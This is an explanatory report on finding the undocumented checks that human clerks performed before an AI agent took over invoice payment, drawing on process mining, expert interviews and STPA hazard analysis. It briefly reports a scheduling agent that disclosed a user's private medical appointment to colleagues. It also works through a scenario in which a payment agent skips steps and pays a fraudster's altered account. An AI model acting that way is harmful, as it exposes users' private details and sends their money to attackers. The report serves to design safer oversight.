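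They tried this on a simulated coffee shop run by four agents, which took orders, managed stock, made drinks and handled refunds. In a workshop, 18 practitioners interacted with the agents for an hour and generated 371 cases, including some failures the researchers had deliberately caused. In the log, they found that the order agent sometimes skipped the step that calculates the total. In one group of 17 similar orders, the barista agent estimated the preparation time first in 13 cases and skipped the estimate in four. All 17 were completed, so someone looking only at the results would not have noticed the difference.

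The first check in the invented company's inventory is whether it has already paid for the same goods under another invoice number. To test whether the agent makes this check, an analyst could use such a log to count how often the agent opened the supplier's earlier invoices before paying. If the agent never opened them and had no other source for them, it can't be making the check. If it did open them, the company still has to test whether the agent compared the goods.

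Of the 18 practitioners, 83% reported at least a moderate improvement in transparency. When asked which insights were most valuable, 78% chose the different paths the agents took, ahead of performance and compliance. The study didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions with the logs, and the researchers work for SAP, which sells process-mining software. The study is good evidence that companies can mine agent records with ordinary tools, but it doesn't show how many lost checks they would find.

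Some models also produce no written reasoning, so an analyst can see that an agent skipped a step but not why. Written reasoning, when available, needs the same caution as the "confession" in the PocketOS case.

In *Agentic Business Process Management*, Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who manage business processes and did not yet have agents. The interviewees already wanted audit logs, with more detail for more complex decisions. They worried that agents would make unauthorised decisions or that over-reliance would weaken human judgement. One argued that an agent replacing an employee needs the same framework the employee had, "because what would the employee do if they encounter difficulties?" That question is worth asking at every decision point.

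Only ten of the 22 knew the term "agentic AI" and none had practical experience with it, so the interviews are evidence of what people expected in 2025 and not of what happened to them. The study ends with six recommendations:

- set clear business goals
- keep agents within legal and ethical limits
- define the roles of people and agents
- tailor the agents' autonomy
- manage the risks
- keep a way to fall back on the old process

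None of them is to record the judgements of the people who are leaving, but an organisation needs to know what those judgements were for before it can sensibly decide when a person should step in.

The similarly titled *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), a research manifesto by 18 researchers, is more ambitious. It proposes "framed autonomy", in which an agent chooses its own steps within a frame of rules about what it must and must not do. For example, a purchasing system might require two people to approve each payment. The manifesto also calls for agents that explain their decisions, discuss and carry out work through conversation, and adapt as conditions change.

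The manifesto lists writing the frame as an unsolved problem. One suggestion it makes is to infer the rules from records of agents that behaved well, and it counts people as agents. If the invented company tried this with its clerks' logs, it would get a rule about changed bank details but nothing about the reasons for the 112 other holds. The frame would look as though it came from real practice, which might make the gap harder to notice. The manifesto is a research agenda and doesn't report a test of the idea.

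### Judgements that leave no event

A clerk who examines an invoice and approves it leaves the same record as a clerk who approves it without looking. The 11,488 invoices that passed with unchanged bank details may include hundreds that a clerk questioned and then approved after remembering, for example, that the supplier always bills twice in December. If the agent lacks that knowledge, it may hold invoices that clerks would have paid, and the clerks' reasons for paying such invoices won't be in the old log.

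System records also leave out phone calls and questions asked in person. A clerk who called the supplier before processing an invoice could settle a doubt without placing a hold, so the number of holds may greatly understate how often clerks intervened. A log can also make the work look more orderly than it was, as the finished files did in Suchman's accounting office.

The opposite error is to count every logged approval as a check. The log contains 2,400 invoice approvals a quarter under the supervisor's name. Suppose 60 of them fall within two minutes on the last afternoon of the month. Nobody can read 60 invoices in two minutes, so she either approved them without looking or had read them earlier on paper. Approvals spaced ten minutes apart aren't proof of careful reading either, because she might have been clicking between agenda items in a meeting.

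## Asking the people who did the work

Only the supervisor can say whether she read those 60 invoices, and only the clerks can say why they held 112 invoices whose bank details hadn't changed. Asking them to describe their jobs is a poor way to find out, because much of their knowledge is tacit. They tend to list the steps they were taught and leave out many of the judgements they make.

### What surgeons left out

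Researchers have measured these omissions in surgeons, who regularly have to explain their work to trainees. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy to a junior doctor. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The lead researcher then went through the film with each surgeon, asked about the decisions, and compiled a list of 26 steps and 16 decisions, including how hard the surgeon could push without causing harm.

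During the lesson, the surgeons had mentioned between 46% and 61% of the steps. They had described only 43%, 25% and 38% of the decisions, although their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. Nobody had an independent list of everything a colonoscopy requires. The list of steps and decisions came from interviews with the same three surgeons, so these figures measure how much the interviews added to the lessons.

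Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt in the main artery of the thigh. Four described it from memory, five had instruments and visual aids, and one, chosen at random, had a structured interview. Surgeons who described the procedure unaided omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. The interview produced a description about 70% more complete and accurate, but only one surgeon was interviewed this way, so some of the difference may be due to the surgeon.

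The most useful figures for an inventory come from *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), a study of cricothyrotomy, in which a surgeon opens the front of the neck so that a patient can breathe. Three surgeons taught the procedure on film, and the researchers compiled the full list of steps after interviewing them and three others. While teaching, the surgeons left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In interviews, they described 44% of all the steps unprompted and 66% with prompts, so a structured interview with one expert still missed about a third.

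Payments clerks may leave out less than surgeons do when describing their work, because surgery depends on hand movements that are hard to put into words. The clerks will probably still omit more decisions than actions, because their training materials include actions such as "match the invoice to the order".

### How many people to interview

Advice on how many experts to interview varies widely. Sullivan and colleagues chose three surgeons because studies in other fields suggested that two to five experts were enough, but they didn't know whether that was true of surgery. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024), a guide for management researchers, gives a minimum of three to five. For tests of surgical skill, the *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* suggests interviewing typically more than 15, or continuing until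 interviews produce nothing new.

In one study, the number of people worth asking depended on what the interviewer wanted to know. *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development* listed the steps and decisions involved in placing a tube in a large vein in the neck, using published descriptions, one interview and a survey of 13 people. The survey added no new steps, but it supplied most of the 39 decisions. One clerk may therefore be enough to describe a procedure, but the judgements involved are spread across the whole team.

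A small payments office should interview every clerk. A large one can start with about five clerks who handled different suppliers, then continue until two or three interviews in a row reveal no new check. Neither should interview only its experts. Brown and colleagues cite an estimate that true experts make up 2–3% of a workforce, and ordinary clerks also made a check when they held a bad invoice.

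### The critical decision method

According to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, Klein and two colleagues developed this interview in 1988 while working with fire commanders. The interviewer and interviewee go through one real incident four times. Brown and colleagues describe the four rounds.

1. The interviewee chooses a difficult case in which they made the decision themselves, and tells the story without interruption. The interviewer then asks what happened just before and just after it.
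2. The interviewer tells the story back and asks for corrections. Together they draw a timeline and mark the points where things could have gone differently.
3. At each of those points, the interviewer asks what the person noticed, how they knew they could trust it, what they were trying to achieve, and which other actions they considered and rejected.
4. The interviewer asks "what if?" What would a beginner have done? What would the person do differently now?

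This method can reveal that several people make the same check in different ways. Militello (2026), who has developed such methods since the 1990s, describes a project at a children's hospital in Cincinnati on recognising sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In 14 interviews, doctors ranging from interns to senior staff described 23 cases. They all needed to know whether blood was reaching the patient's hands and feet but assessed this differently, and the team listed the signs each doctor had used.

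An interview can take up to two hours, and the interviewer has to learn the vocabulary of the job beforehand. The analysis takes much longer. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of expertise captured. At that rate, interviewing three clerks for two hours each would mean 180 to 210 hours of work, or about five weeks for one person. An inventory needs less detail than a surgical course, so it should take less time.

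The method's main weakness here is that people choose memorable incidents, while many of the lost checks were routine. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, a study of anaesthesia, instead asked staff to comment on written scenarios based on complex but everyday situations the researchers had observed. A payments office can avoid the problem by choosing which invoices to ask staff about.

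### Shorter interviews, thinking aloud and observation

The US Navy wanted methods that its training staff could use without a long apprenticeship, so Militello led the development of applied cognitive task analysis. It has three parts, which an interviewer can use together or separately.

- For the task diagram, the interviewee splits the job into three to six steps and identifies the ones that need difficult judgement. This takes about 20 minutes.
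- In the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks for short examples of expertise, such as a time when the interviewee noticed something that others had missed. A good version for a payments office would be "When did the system say an invoice matched and you didn't believe it?"
- In the simulation interview, the interviewee works through a made-up case and then answers questions about each decision.

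Militello tested the methods with 23 graduate students who had never done this kind of interview. After a six-hour workshop, they interviewed firefighters or naval technicians, and raters found the students' material relevant and accurate. A company could probably train two of its own staff in a day, though the trial didn't measure how much the students missed.

The simulation interview also suits a large workforce, because everyone can be given the same cases. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues had 102 anaesthetists work through four simulated emergencies and interviewed them about their decisions. If 40 clerks are about to leave, the company could give them all the same ten invoices and look for the ones they disagree on.

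Thinking aloud means doing the work while saying whatever comes to mind. It needs little preparation and relies much less on memory, and former clerks can do it with old invoices. *The Think Aloud Method*, a practical guide, includes a warm-up because few people are used to talking while they work. The observer should say little beyond "please keep talking", since asking "why?" invites the clerk to construct an explanation. Even then, the clerk may never mention a judgement that has become automatic. Sullivan's surgeons left out more than half of their decisions while thinking aloud.

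An observer who sits beside a clerk can see much of what the log leaves out, but not what the clerk is worried about. People may also take more care when someone is watching. Observation is slow too, because with 112 unexplained holds in a quarter, someone watching the whole office would see fewer than two a day.

Observing people at work and then interviewing them can show why they did what they did. In *Getting inside the expert head* (2018), four trauma specialists wore eye-tracking glasses while leading ten real resuscitations, then answered questions while watching the recordings. Collecting the cases took 18 months. An office could do much the same in an afternoon by recording a volunteer's screen and asking questions during playback.

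### Hindsight and invented reasons

A clerk who knows that an invoice turned out to be false may remember being suspicious when she wasn't. She may also unknowingly make up a sensible reason for something she did out of habit.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that people forget and may invent reasons to justify a decision. They reply that the interviews are meant to explore how somebody handled a situation, not to establish exactly what happened. That is a fair defence of research into expertise, but it doesn't help here, because an inventory has to record whether somebody made a check.

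Militello cites research in which people described an incident the same way three and five months after the first interview. This suggests that they forgot little in that time, but people can also repeat a wrong explanation consistently. The people in Polanyi's experiment named the wrong syllables, and they might have given the same answer if asked again.

The interviewer can hide the outcome of the case from the clerk, let her describe what happened before showing her the log, and accept "I don't know" as an answer, since a clerk pressed for a reason will usually give one even if she doesn't know.

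The interviewer can also test the reason someone gives for a check. If a clerk says she held an invoice because it was for a round sum, the interviewer can show her 20 similar old invoices, ten of them for round sums, and ask which she would hold. If she holds the same number from each group, the round sum probably wasn't the cue. She may still be right about what worried her, such as a supplier charging for hours it hadn't worked. The inventory should record the worry and the cue separately, because the condition to protect can be correct even if a rule based on the cue would fail.

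### Thirty of the unexplained holds

The invented company picks 30 of the 112 holds at random and pays the three clerks who placed them to come back. Each clerk sees the invoice, order, delivery record and emails as they were on the day. Most of these conversations take about 15 minutes, but the interviewer goes through a few holds in full, including Clerk B's hold on invoice 4471, which was for €7,400 from a company that supplies and fits warehouse shelving. This is part of the invented interview.

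| Probe | Question | Clerk B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Story | What happened with this invoice? | I held it as soon as it came in, because they hadn't finished the job. |
| Timeline | You matched it at 10:40 and held it at 10:52. What did you do in between? | I must have looked at their old invoices. They had billed us early before. |
| Cue | What made you look? | The delivery record was complete, but that only meant the shelves had arrived. The bill was for fitting them too. |
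| Goal | What were you trying to prevent? | Paying for everything while they still had work to do. It's hard to get them back after that. |
| Alternatives | Did you think of asking the supplier? | No, they would have told me it was done. I phoned the warehouse. |
| What if | What if the bill had been for €400? | I would have paid it. |
| Beginner | What would a new clerk have done? | Paid it. Everything matched. |

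Clerk B's first answer contains some hindsight. When she placed the hold, she only suspected that the work was unfinished, and the phone call confirmed it. Her memory of holding the invoice immediately was also wrong, and the log prompted her to recall the search. "I must have looked" is weaker evidence than "I looked", so the interviewer should ask the warehouse whether anyone remembers the call.

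In the 30 conversations, clerks said they held nine invoices because the work might not be finished, six because they had heard that the supplier was failing, and four because an email in a director's name pressed for quick payment. Three looked like duplicates, which the inventory already covers, and three lacked some paperwork. For the other five, the clerks couldn't remember or gave no reason.

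If nine out of 30 is typical, worries about unfinished work explain about 34 of the 112 holds, although the true number could easily be from 20 to 50. The sample may also have missed a reason. If six of the 112 holds had the same rare cause, there is about a 15% chance that none was among the 30. Going through the other 82 at 15 minutes each would take about 20 hours, which seems worth doing.

The answers lead to three new entries in the inventory. As before, a real record would name people.

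| Field | Entry 4 | Entry 5 | Entry 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision point | Match the invoice or hold it | Match the invoice or hold it | Match the invoice or hold it |
| Who held it | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk |
| Information used | Order, delivery record, earlier invoices, a call to the warehouse | Calls from the supplier's unpaid subcontractors, news from purchasing | Covering email, knowledge of how the director writes |
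| Power to stop | Hold the invoice until the work is done | Hold the invoice and ask purchasing | Hold the invoice and phone the director's office |
| Check | The supplier has finished the work it is billing for | The supplier can still deliver what the company is paying for in advance | The director named in the email asked for this payment |
| Evidence | Confirmed. Two clerks described it separately, and the warehouse remembers the calls | Confirmed in part. All six holds came from one clerk, and no record shows what she had heard | Confirmed. The four emails are still in the shared mailbox, and the director's assistant remembers two calls |
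| Current replacement | Nothing. The agent treats a complete delivery record as proof | Nothing. Purchasing may know, but nobody asks | Nothing. The agent doesn't receive the emails |
| Owner | Accounts payable manager | Head of purchasing | Finance director |

In entry 6, the agent is safer than a clerk in one respect, because it never reads the email and so can't be hurried by it. But the same email may persuade somebody in purchasing to create an order, and the agent will then match the false invoice to that order.

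The 112 holds also leave out doubts that clerks settled without placing a hold. The knowledge audit questions are better for finding those, as long as the interviewer asks for an actual example each time.

### What language models can do

Interviews are slow and expensive, so several teams have tried giving part of the work to language models. The most ambitious claim is the title of a study by Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They compared two sets of guidance for maths tutors. The first was a three-step method that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with four expert tutors. For the second, Cho and colleagues gave 320 real tutoring conversations to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to work out how the experts think. Each conversation contained a child's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply.

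They then recruited 500 people online who had never tutored maths, 100 for each of five groups, and kept the 456 who followed the instructions and passed an attention check. One group received the interview-based steps, another received the steps the model had drawn from the conversations, two received other versions written by the model, and the last had no guidance. Everyone wrote replies to children's mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies out of ten for usefulness and caring. The group with the interview-based steps scored 0.43 points below the experts, while the group with the steps drawn from conversations scored 0.09 points above them.

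Most of that advantage was in caring, and the two groups did not differ significantly in usefulness. The model's guidance had two separate steps for acknowledging effort and giving encouragement, whereas the interview-based version listed encouragement among many options. So the experiment partly compares how prominently the two documents recommend kindness. It also does not test whether either set of steps describes what the experts were thinking, so "explain" in the title is too strong.

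A tutor's reply also gives a model much more information than a hold does. A model could use the 112 held invoices and their emails to suggest reasons for the holds, but those records wouldn't show that a subcontractor had phoned to complain about not being paid. The interviewer should hear the clerk's own account before mentioning the model's suggestions, because a clerk who can't remember may agree with any plausible reason.

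A model might also find the right person to ask. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that questions employees to find out what a table of company data means. It tends to start with junior staff and moves on to anyone they recommend. In 864 simulations, it recovered complete knowledge of a table 94.9% of the time, and it could do so without reaching the only specialist.

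However, language models played all the employees. The missing knowledge was facts about the table that a simulated employee could state when asked, so the test left out the difficulty the surgeons had. The agent's habit of following recommendations about whom to ask next is still worth copying, and any interviewer can do so by asking at the end who else would know.

In *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) pair an expert with a second person whose job is to question the expert's reasoning, and they use transcripts of the conversations to train language models. In their experiment, they formed the pair themselves and discussed fiction writing. Three language models then rated 20 explanations from their conversations and 20 that the expert wrote alone, without knowing which was which.

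The conversations scored far higher for natural reasoning, at 4.80 against 1.30, but the explanations people wrote alone contained significantly more information. The conversations also scored somewhat better for complete reasoning and for considering alternatives, though those differences could have been due to chance. An inventory needs completeness and alternatives much more than natural prose, so on this evidence an employer has little reason to pay for a second person.

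*KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a report from Shanghai Kupas Technology and Tongji University, describes a system for organising what experts have already said and written. The system turned 1,576 files from 20 practitioners, including a mediator who settles disputes over workplace injuries, into rules, examples and procedures for AI agents. On 177 professional questions, an agent scored 70.63 without this material, 79.75 when it could search the original files, and 89.58 with the organised version.

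Organising the material therefore seems to help an agent more than letting it search old documents. The scores measure the quality of the answers, not how many of the practitioners' judgements were missing from the files. The platform's case form is useful even without the software. It has separate fields for context, cues, judgement, action, limits and outcome, and it distinguishes what the practitioner reported from what a model inferred. An inventory should also make this distinction, or readers may later mistake a model's guess for a clerk's testimony.

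### When an answer could cost someone a job

A clerk whose job is at risk may exaggerate the checks she did, or she may have a reason to say little if her answers will train her replacement. Neither the surgical studies nor the four AI projects tested how people respond in these situations. The surgeons weren't describing their work to someone who planned to replace them, and Zou and Xu were interviewing each other for their own paper.

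The closest evidence on whether workers would mislead an interviewer is indirect. Meta's employees petitioned against a tool that recorded their keystrokes to train AI, so some workers resist handing over this kind of information, but that doesn't show they would mislead someone who asked for it. In the Robodebt case, frontline staff volunteered what they knew and managers ignored them.

Exaggerations are easier to detect than omissions. If a clerk says she often stopped duplicate payments, the interviewer can ask for an example and look for it in the records. But the interviewer can't easily tell a clerk who is withholding something from one who has forgotten it. Separate interviews with her colleagues or the teams she used to call may reveal what she left out.

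Fair terms can reduce both problems. The employer should decide what will happen to people's jobs before the interviews and put it in writing, so that nobody can gain or lose a job because of their answers. The interviewer shouldn't be the person who chooses whom to dismiss. Former staff should be paid the same whatever they say, since paying them for each check they report would encourage them to invent some.

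*Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) proposes terms for a system that would preserve the knowledge of experts in the energy industry. Experts would consent in writing to what the company records, how it uses the material, who can see it and how long the company keeps it. Participation would be voluntary, and experts could withdraw or have their contributions deleted. A separate agreement would settle who owns the material. The system is still a design, so nobody knows whether these terms would make people more candid.

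Some of these promises are also harder to keep than they sound. Taking part is hardly voluntary if a clerk thinks refusing will count against her. Deleting a contribution is difficult once the company has built a rule on it or trained an agent with it. For an inventory, the company could more realistically promise to delete the recording and the clerk's name on request but keep the condition, and explain this before she agrees.

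People also need to be able to admit that they skipped a check. The invented company's supervisor still works there, and she may fear getting into trouble if she tells the truth about those 60 approvals. If the company promises not to discipline her for her answer, she may say that she never read what she approved. The company would then know that those approvals tested nothing and that restoring her signature would not bring back a check.

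## Using hazard analysis to work out what each decision protected against

In the invented company, the payment software shows that the treasury officer removed 11 payments from batches in the last quarter before the company deployed the agent. Nine of the 11 were going to accounts that had recently changed, compared with about one in 30 of all payments. The officer explains, "If the account looked new, I took it out and phoned them."

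The record and the answer are enough to confirm the third entry in the inventory, which had been a candidate, but they don't show what the officer was preventing. The officer might have been catching account numbers that a clerk had mistyped, and software that tests check digits would catch most of those. But if the danger was a fraudster supplying a valid account of his own, the same software would accept it. The company has to know which danger it faces before it chooses a replacement.

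STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) helps here because it starts from the harm and works back to the decision. Analysts use it to find how control over a process could become unsafe even when no part is broken. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's motion triggered the devices as designed, and nobody could drive the cars off until tow trucks came.

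In a hazard analysis, the analyst lists the harms to prevent, maps who controls what, asks how each action could be unsafe, and then looks for reasons why that might happen. Engineers usually do this for a system they are designing. To find lost checks, an organisation can map who controls what in the workflow before and after the agent's deployment, then compare the two maps. No published study appears to have tested this on work that an AI agent took over, so nobody knows what share of lost checks it would find.

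### Losses and hazards

A loss is damage to something a stakeholder values, such as life, money or privacy. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reschedules meetings when they clash and emails the people invited. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting to make room, then discloses details of the appointment in its email to colleagues. The losses in this case include the leak of private information, because the user values privacy, and a late update, because the colleagues value prompt notice. A human assistant would probably have left out the reason for the change without being told to.

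The invented company lists two losses. It could lose money, or a supplier could stop delivering because it has not received its money.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. It has to be something the organisation can control. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. Similarly, the company can't stop fraudsters from writing to it, but it can control where it sends money. It identifies three hazards:

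- **H1:** The company sends a payment to an account that doesn't belong to the supplier.
- **H2:** The company pays money it does not owe.
- **H3:** The company leaves a valid invoice unpaid after the due date.

Restating a hazard as the condition that would prevent it gives a constraint. For H1, the constraint is that the company must send payments only to accounts that belong to the supplier. A second kind of constraint limits the damage if the hazard happens anyway. For example, if a payment goes to the wrong account, the company must find out in time to ask the bank to recall it.

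"The treasury officer did not check the account" would be a poor hazard because it names one person's omission. An analyst who started there could overlook every other way money might reach the wrong account. Leaving people out of the hazards also lets the analyst discover the need for a check that everyone who performed it has forgotten.

### The workflow before and after

A control structure shows who or what controls a process. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It takes control actions, such as releasing a payment, and receives feedback about the results. It bases its actions on a process model, which is its internal representation of the process, and those actions can be unsafe when the model is wrong.

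These are the invented company's two structures for paying an invoice.

| Part of the structure | Before the agent | After the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who releases payments | Treasury officer | Agent |
| What else that controller can do | Remove a payment from the batch | Remove a payment, hold or approve an invoice, change a supplier's bank details |
| Who can change bank details | Clerks | Agent |
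| Who can refuse the invoice first | Supervisor, above €5,000 | Supervisor, above €50,000 |
| Feedback before release | The last account the company paid, on screen beside the new one, and a call to the supplier | The account in the supplier file |
| Belief about the account | It is the supplier's if it hasn't changed or the supplier has confirmed it | It is the supplier's if it is in the file |
| Feedback after release | The officer read the bank's notices of returned payments, and clerks read suppliers' emails | None. The agent marks the invoice as paid when it releases the money |

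The comparison of access rights had already produced most of the first four rows, but the rows on feedback and belief are new. The agent fills in the supplier file from the invoice and later uses that file to decide where to pay, so an account can pass simply because it was on the invoice.

Leveson and Thomas work out what feedback a controller needs by starting with a responsibility, asking what the controller must know to carry it out, and then asking what could supply that knowledge. For instance, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it must know when the aircraft is skidding, which it can learn from the speed of the wheels.

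An organisation looking for lost checks can go through the same procedure backwards. It starts with feedback that people used to get and the agent doesn't, then asks what they learned from it and what that knowledge let them prevent. Clerk B learned from her call to the warehouse whether the fitters had finished, so she could avoid paying for unfinished work. The treasury officer learned from the bank's notices that a payment had failed. Nobody had mentioned those notices in an interview, and they suggest that the inventory should also include a check that the money reached the supplier.

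A lost feedback path is often a sign of an implicit judgement, since people seldom phone a supplier unless something is bothering them. It is only a clue, because people make some calls out of habit or courtesy. A judgement can also depend entirely on memory, in which case there is no feedback path to find.

People may rely on feedback without knowing it. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals in a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. Leveson and Thomas explain that a real aircraft dips slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator didn't reproduce the dip, so pilots pressed the brakes harder and for longer. A pilot asked to list the instruments needed for braking would probably not have included the dip.

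Like the access records, the map shows only what people could do. Evidence that the officer actually phoned suppliers has to come from the records of removed payments and the officer's account.

### How releasing a payment could be unsafe

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. The analyst considers four types for every control action. The table applies them to "release payment" and adds a column for the people who might once have prevented the problem.

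| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Who could have stopped it before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not release payment for a valid invoice by the due date | H3 | A clerk, after an email from the supplier |
| Given | The agent releases a payment when the account in the file belongs to someone else | H1 | A clerk or the treasury officer |
| Given | The agent releases a payment for goods the company has already paid for under another invoice number | H2 | A clerk |
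| Badly timed | The agent releases a payment before the supplier has finished the work | H2 | A clerk, after calling the warehouse |
| Stopped too soon or too late | The agent keeps a monthly payment for leased forklifts running after the company has returned them | H2 | Unknown |

The last type applies only to actions that continue over time, so it covers a monthly payment but not a single one. The forklift row is useful because neither the logs nor the interviews produced it. The interviews focused on held invoices, and a payment that repeats automatically may never result in one. The company can now ask who used to cancel such payments and add the answer to the inventory.

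Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are "provably complete". That claim covers the ways an action can be unsafe, but not the contexts that make it unsafe, so an analyst could fill in every cell and still never think of the forklifts.

They also say that the context must describe the true situation, not what the controller believes. "The agent releases a payment when it wrongly thinks the account is the supplier's" mixes the unsafe action with one possible cause, and causes belong in the next step. An existing safeguard doesn't justify leaving out a row, because that safeguard may disappear too, as happened in Uber's test cars.

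Reversing the second row gives the constraint that the treasury officer had been enforcing: nobody may release a payment to an account unless it belongs to the supplier. The officer enforced it with the phone call. Leveson and Thomas advise against writing a particular solution into a constraint, because that can hide a better one.

The inventory already contained almost the same condition, so for this entry STPA mostly confirms an earlier guess. It adds the connection to H1 and both losses, and a precise statement of the knowledge the agent lacks.

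### How a fraudster could get paid

A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action might happen and how it leads to a loss. The invented company writes the following scenario for the second row.

A supplier emails a genuine invoice for €18,300. A fraudster who has broken into the supplier's email replaces the account number on the attachment. The goods have arrived, so the invoice matches the order and the delivery record. The agent holds about half of the invoices with changed bank details, but it lets this one through. It copies the new account into the supplier file, approves the invoice because it is below €50,000, and releases the money. The supplier later emails the clerks' shared mailbox to ask for payment, but the agent can't read that mailbox and nobody else has taken it over. By the time someone notices, the fraudster has withdrawn the money. The company has lost €18,300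 and may still owe it to the supplier.

Every part of the system worked. The department head who looks at monthly costs would see nothing wrong, because the company did buy those goods at that price.

To find such scenarios, the analyst asks why the controller's beliefs might be false. The feedback could be wrong, late or missing, or the controller could misread or ignore it. For security, Leveson and Thomas also ask how an adversary could fake, alter or block the feedback. Here the fraudster has altered the agent's only evidence about the account.

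That question also shows that the officer's call was valuable because it used the phone number in the signed contract, a route the fraudster did not control. If the company let the agent email suppliers about new accounts, the fraudster could answer from the supplier's own address. The replacement check therefore has to use a source that someone who can alter the invoice can't also alter. "Confirm new bank details with the supplier" sounds like the old check but leaves out that requirement.

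Scenarios also have to cover safe actions that go wrong afterwards. Suppose the agent pays the correct account, but the supplier has closed it and the bank sends the money back. The agent has already marked the invoice as paid, so it doesn't try again. Leveson and Thomas describe a controller assuming that its earlier action succeeded as a common flaw. The treasury officer used to read the bank's notices and could have corrected the record.

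### Why a person might make the wrong decision

Someone usually remains in the new structure, and that person can be wrong too. Megan France's 2017 MIT thesis, *Engineering for humans*, extended STPA with more guidance on why an unsafe action can seem reasonable to the person taking it. In a paper with the same main title, France and Thomas (2017) applied the extension to the pilots' attempts to recover from a stall in the Air France 447 accident.

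*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), a joint project of General Motors and MIT, sets out the steps. The analyst starts with an unsafe action, such as a driver failing to brake when the parking computer doesn't react to an obstacle. The analyst then lists what the driver would have to know, how the driver could be mistaken about it, and why the driver's beliefs might not have kept up with events. For example, the parking system may have switched itself off and the driver didn't notice, or noticed and didn't understand. Finally, the analyst asks why a driver who knows everything necessary might still not brake, perhaps because they are waiting for the computer to act.

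In the invented company, the supervisor still approves invoices above €50,000, so the method applies to her. If she approves one with a false bank account, it may be because she believes someone has already confirmed the account, since the clerks often phoned suppliers before an invoice reached her. Her task has not changed, but that belief is no longer true. The company should ask her what she assumes the agent has checked, then compare her answer with what it does check.

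### What happened when cars took over more of the parking

The same parking study is the closest precedent for a before-and-after comparison. Green and colleagues analysed four versions of the system, each more automated than the last, and counted the unsafe control actions of the driver and the computer.

| What the computer does | Driver's unsafe actions | Computer's unsafe actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
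| Steers | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Also brakes | 41 | 13 | 54 |
| Also changes gear and accelerates | 38 | 28 | 66 |
| Also watches for obstacles and responds | 44 | 28 | 72 |

Automation barely changed the number of unsafe actions the driver could take, but it changed which ones were possible. The third and fourth versions shared 32 of these actions, so giving the computer the job of watching for obstacles removed six and created 12. An analyst who compared only the totals, 38 and 44, would have missed the six that disappeared. Comparing the lists row by row is better for an inventory.

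The counts don't measure danger, because one unsafe action may be far more likely or more harmful than another, and an analyst can split one row into two. The driver also stayed in the car in every version, whereas the clerks have left the invented company. The study is good evidence that STPA can compare versions of a system at different levels of automation, but it didn't test whether the comparison finds judgements that people had never written down.

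### STPA on AI systems, and AI systems that do STPA

Engineers developed STPA for machines such as aircraft, and an AI agent is harder to predict than a brake controller. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried the method on three AI systems: one that warns doctors about possible sepsis in premature babies, one that sets insulin doses and one that generates images for storyboards. They concluded that its main concepts and steps apply, but that analysts have to adapt them when a model is opaque, acts on its own or produces complex output. The researchers judged their own analyses, so the study shows that the method is workable but doesn't establish that it is better than the alternatives.

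Other researchers use language models to do some of the analysis. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help at each step of analysing an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50 with human supervision. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They say that without the model they would have missed the hazard that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions.

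They also used the method on their own proposed safeguards. They had planned a dashboard to monitor the app, and found that nothing in the plan ensured anyone would look at it regularly. An organisation could easily make the same mistake when it replaces a clerk with an alert.

Hong and colleagues' list of 50 hazards is less useful than its length suggests. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten, and some of the 50 concern problems like poor personalisation. The list is also the only worked example in a position paper, and Hong and colleagues don't compare it with an expert's list, so nobody can tell what the model left out.

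*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a smaller role. Engineers write the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. GPT-4o then receives an image of the structure and proposes unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, and an engineer rejects the wrong ones. The paper reports high accuracy, but two earlier studies it cites found that about half or fewer of a model's suggestions were correct.

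Their test used a case from *STPA Handbook*, which has been public since 2018, so the answers may have been in the model's training data. Reviewing a model's suggestions also catches errors but not omissions. Still, this division of labour would suit an inventory. A model can do the repetitive work of going through the four types, but people have to draw the old structure because the model has no way to find out that the treasury officer used to phone suppliers.

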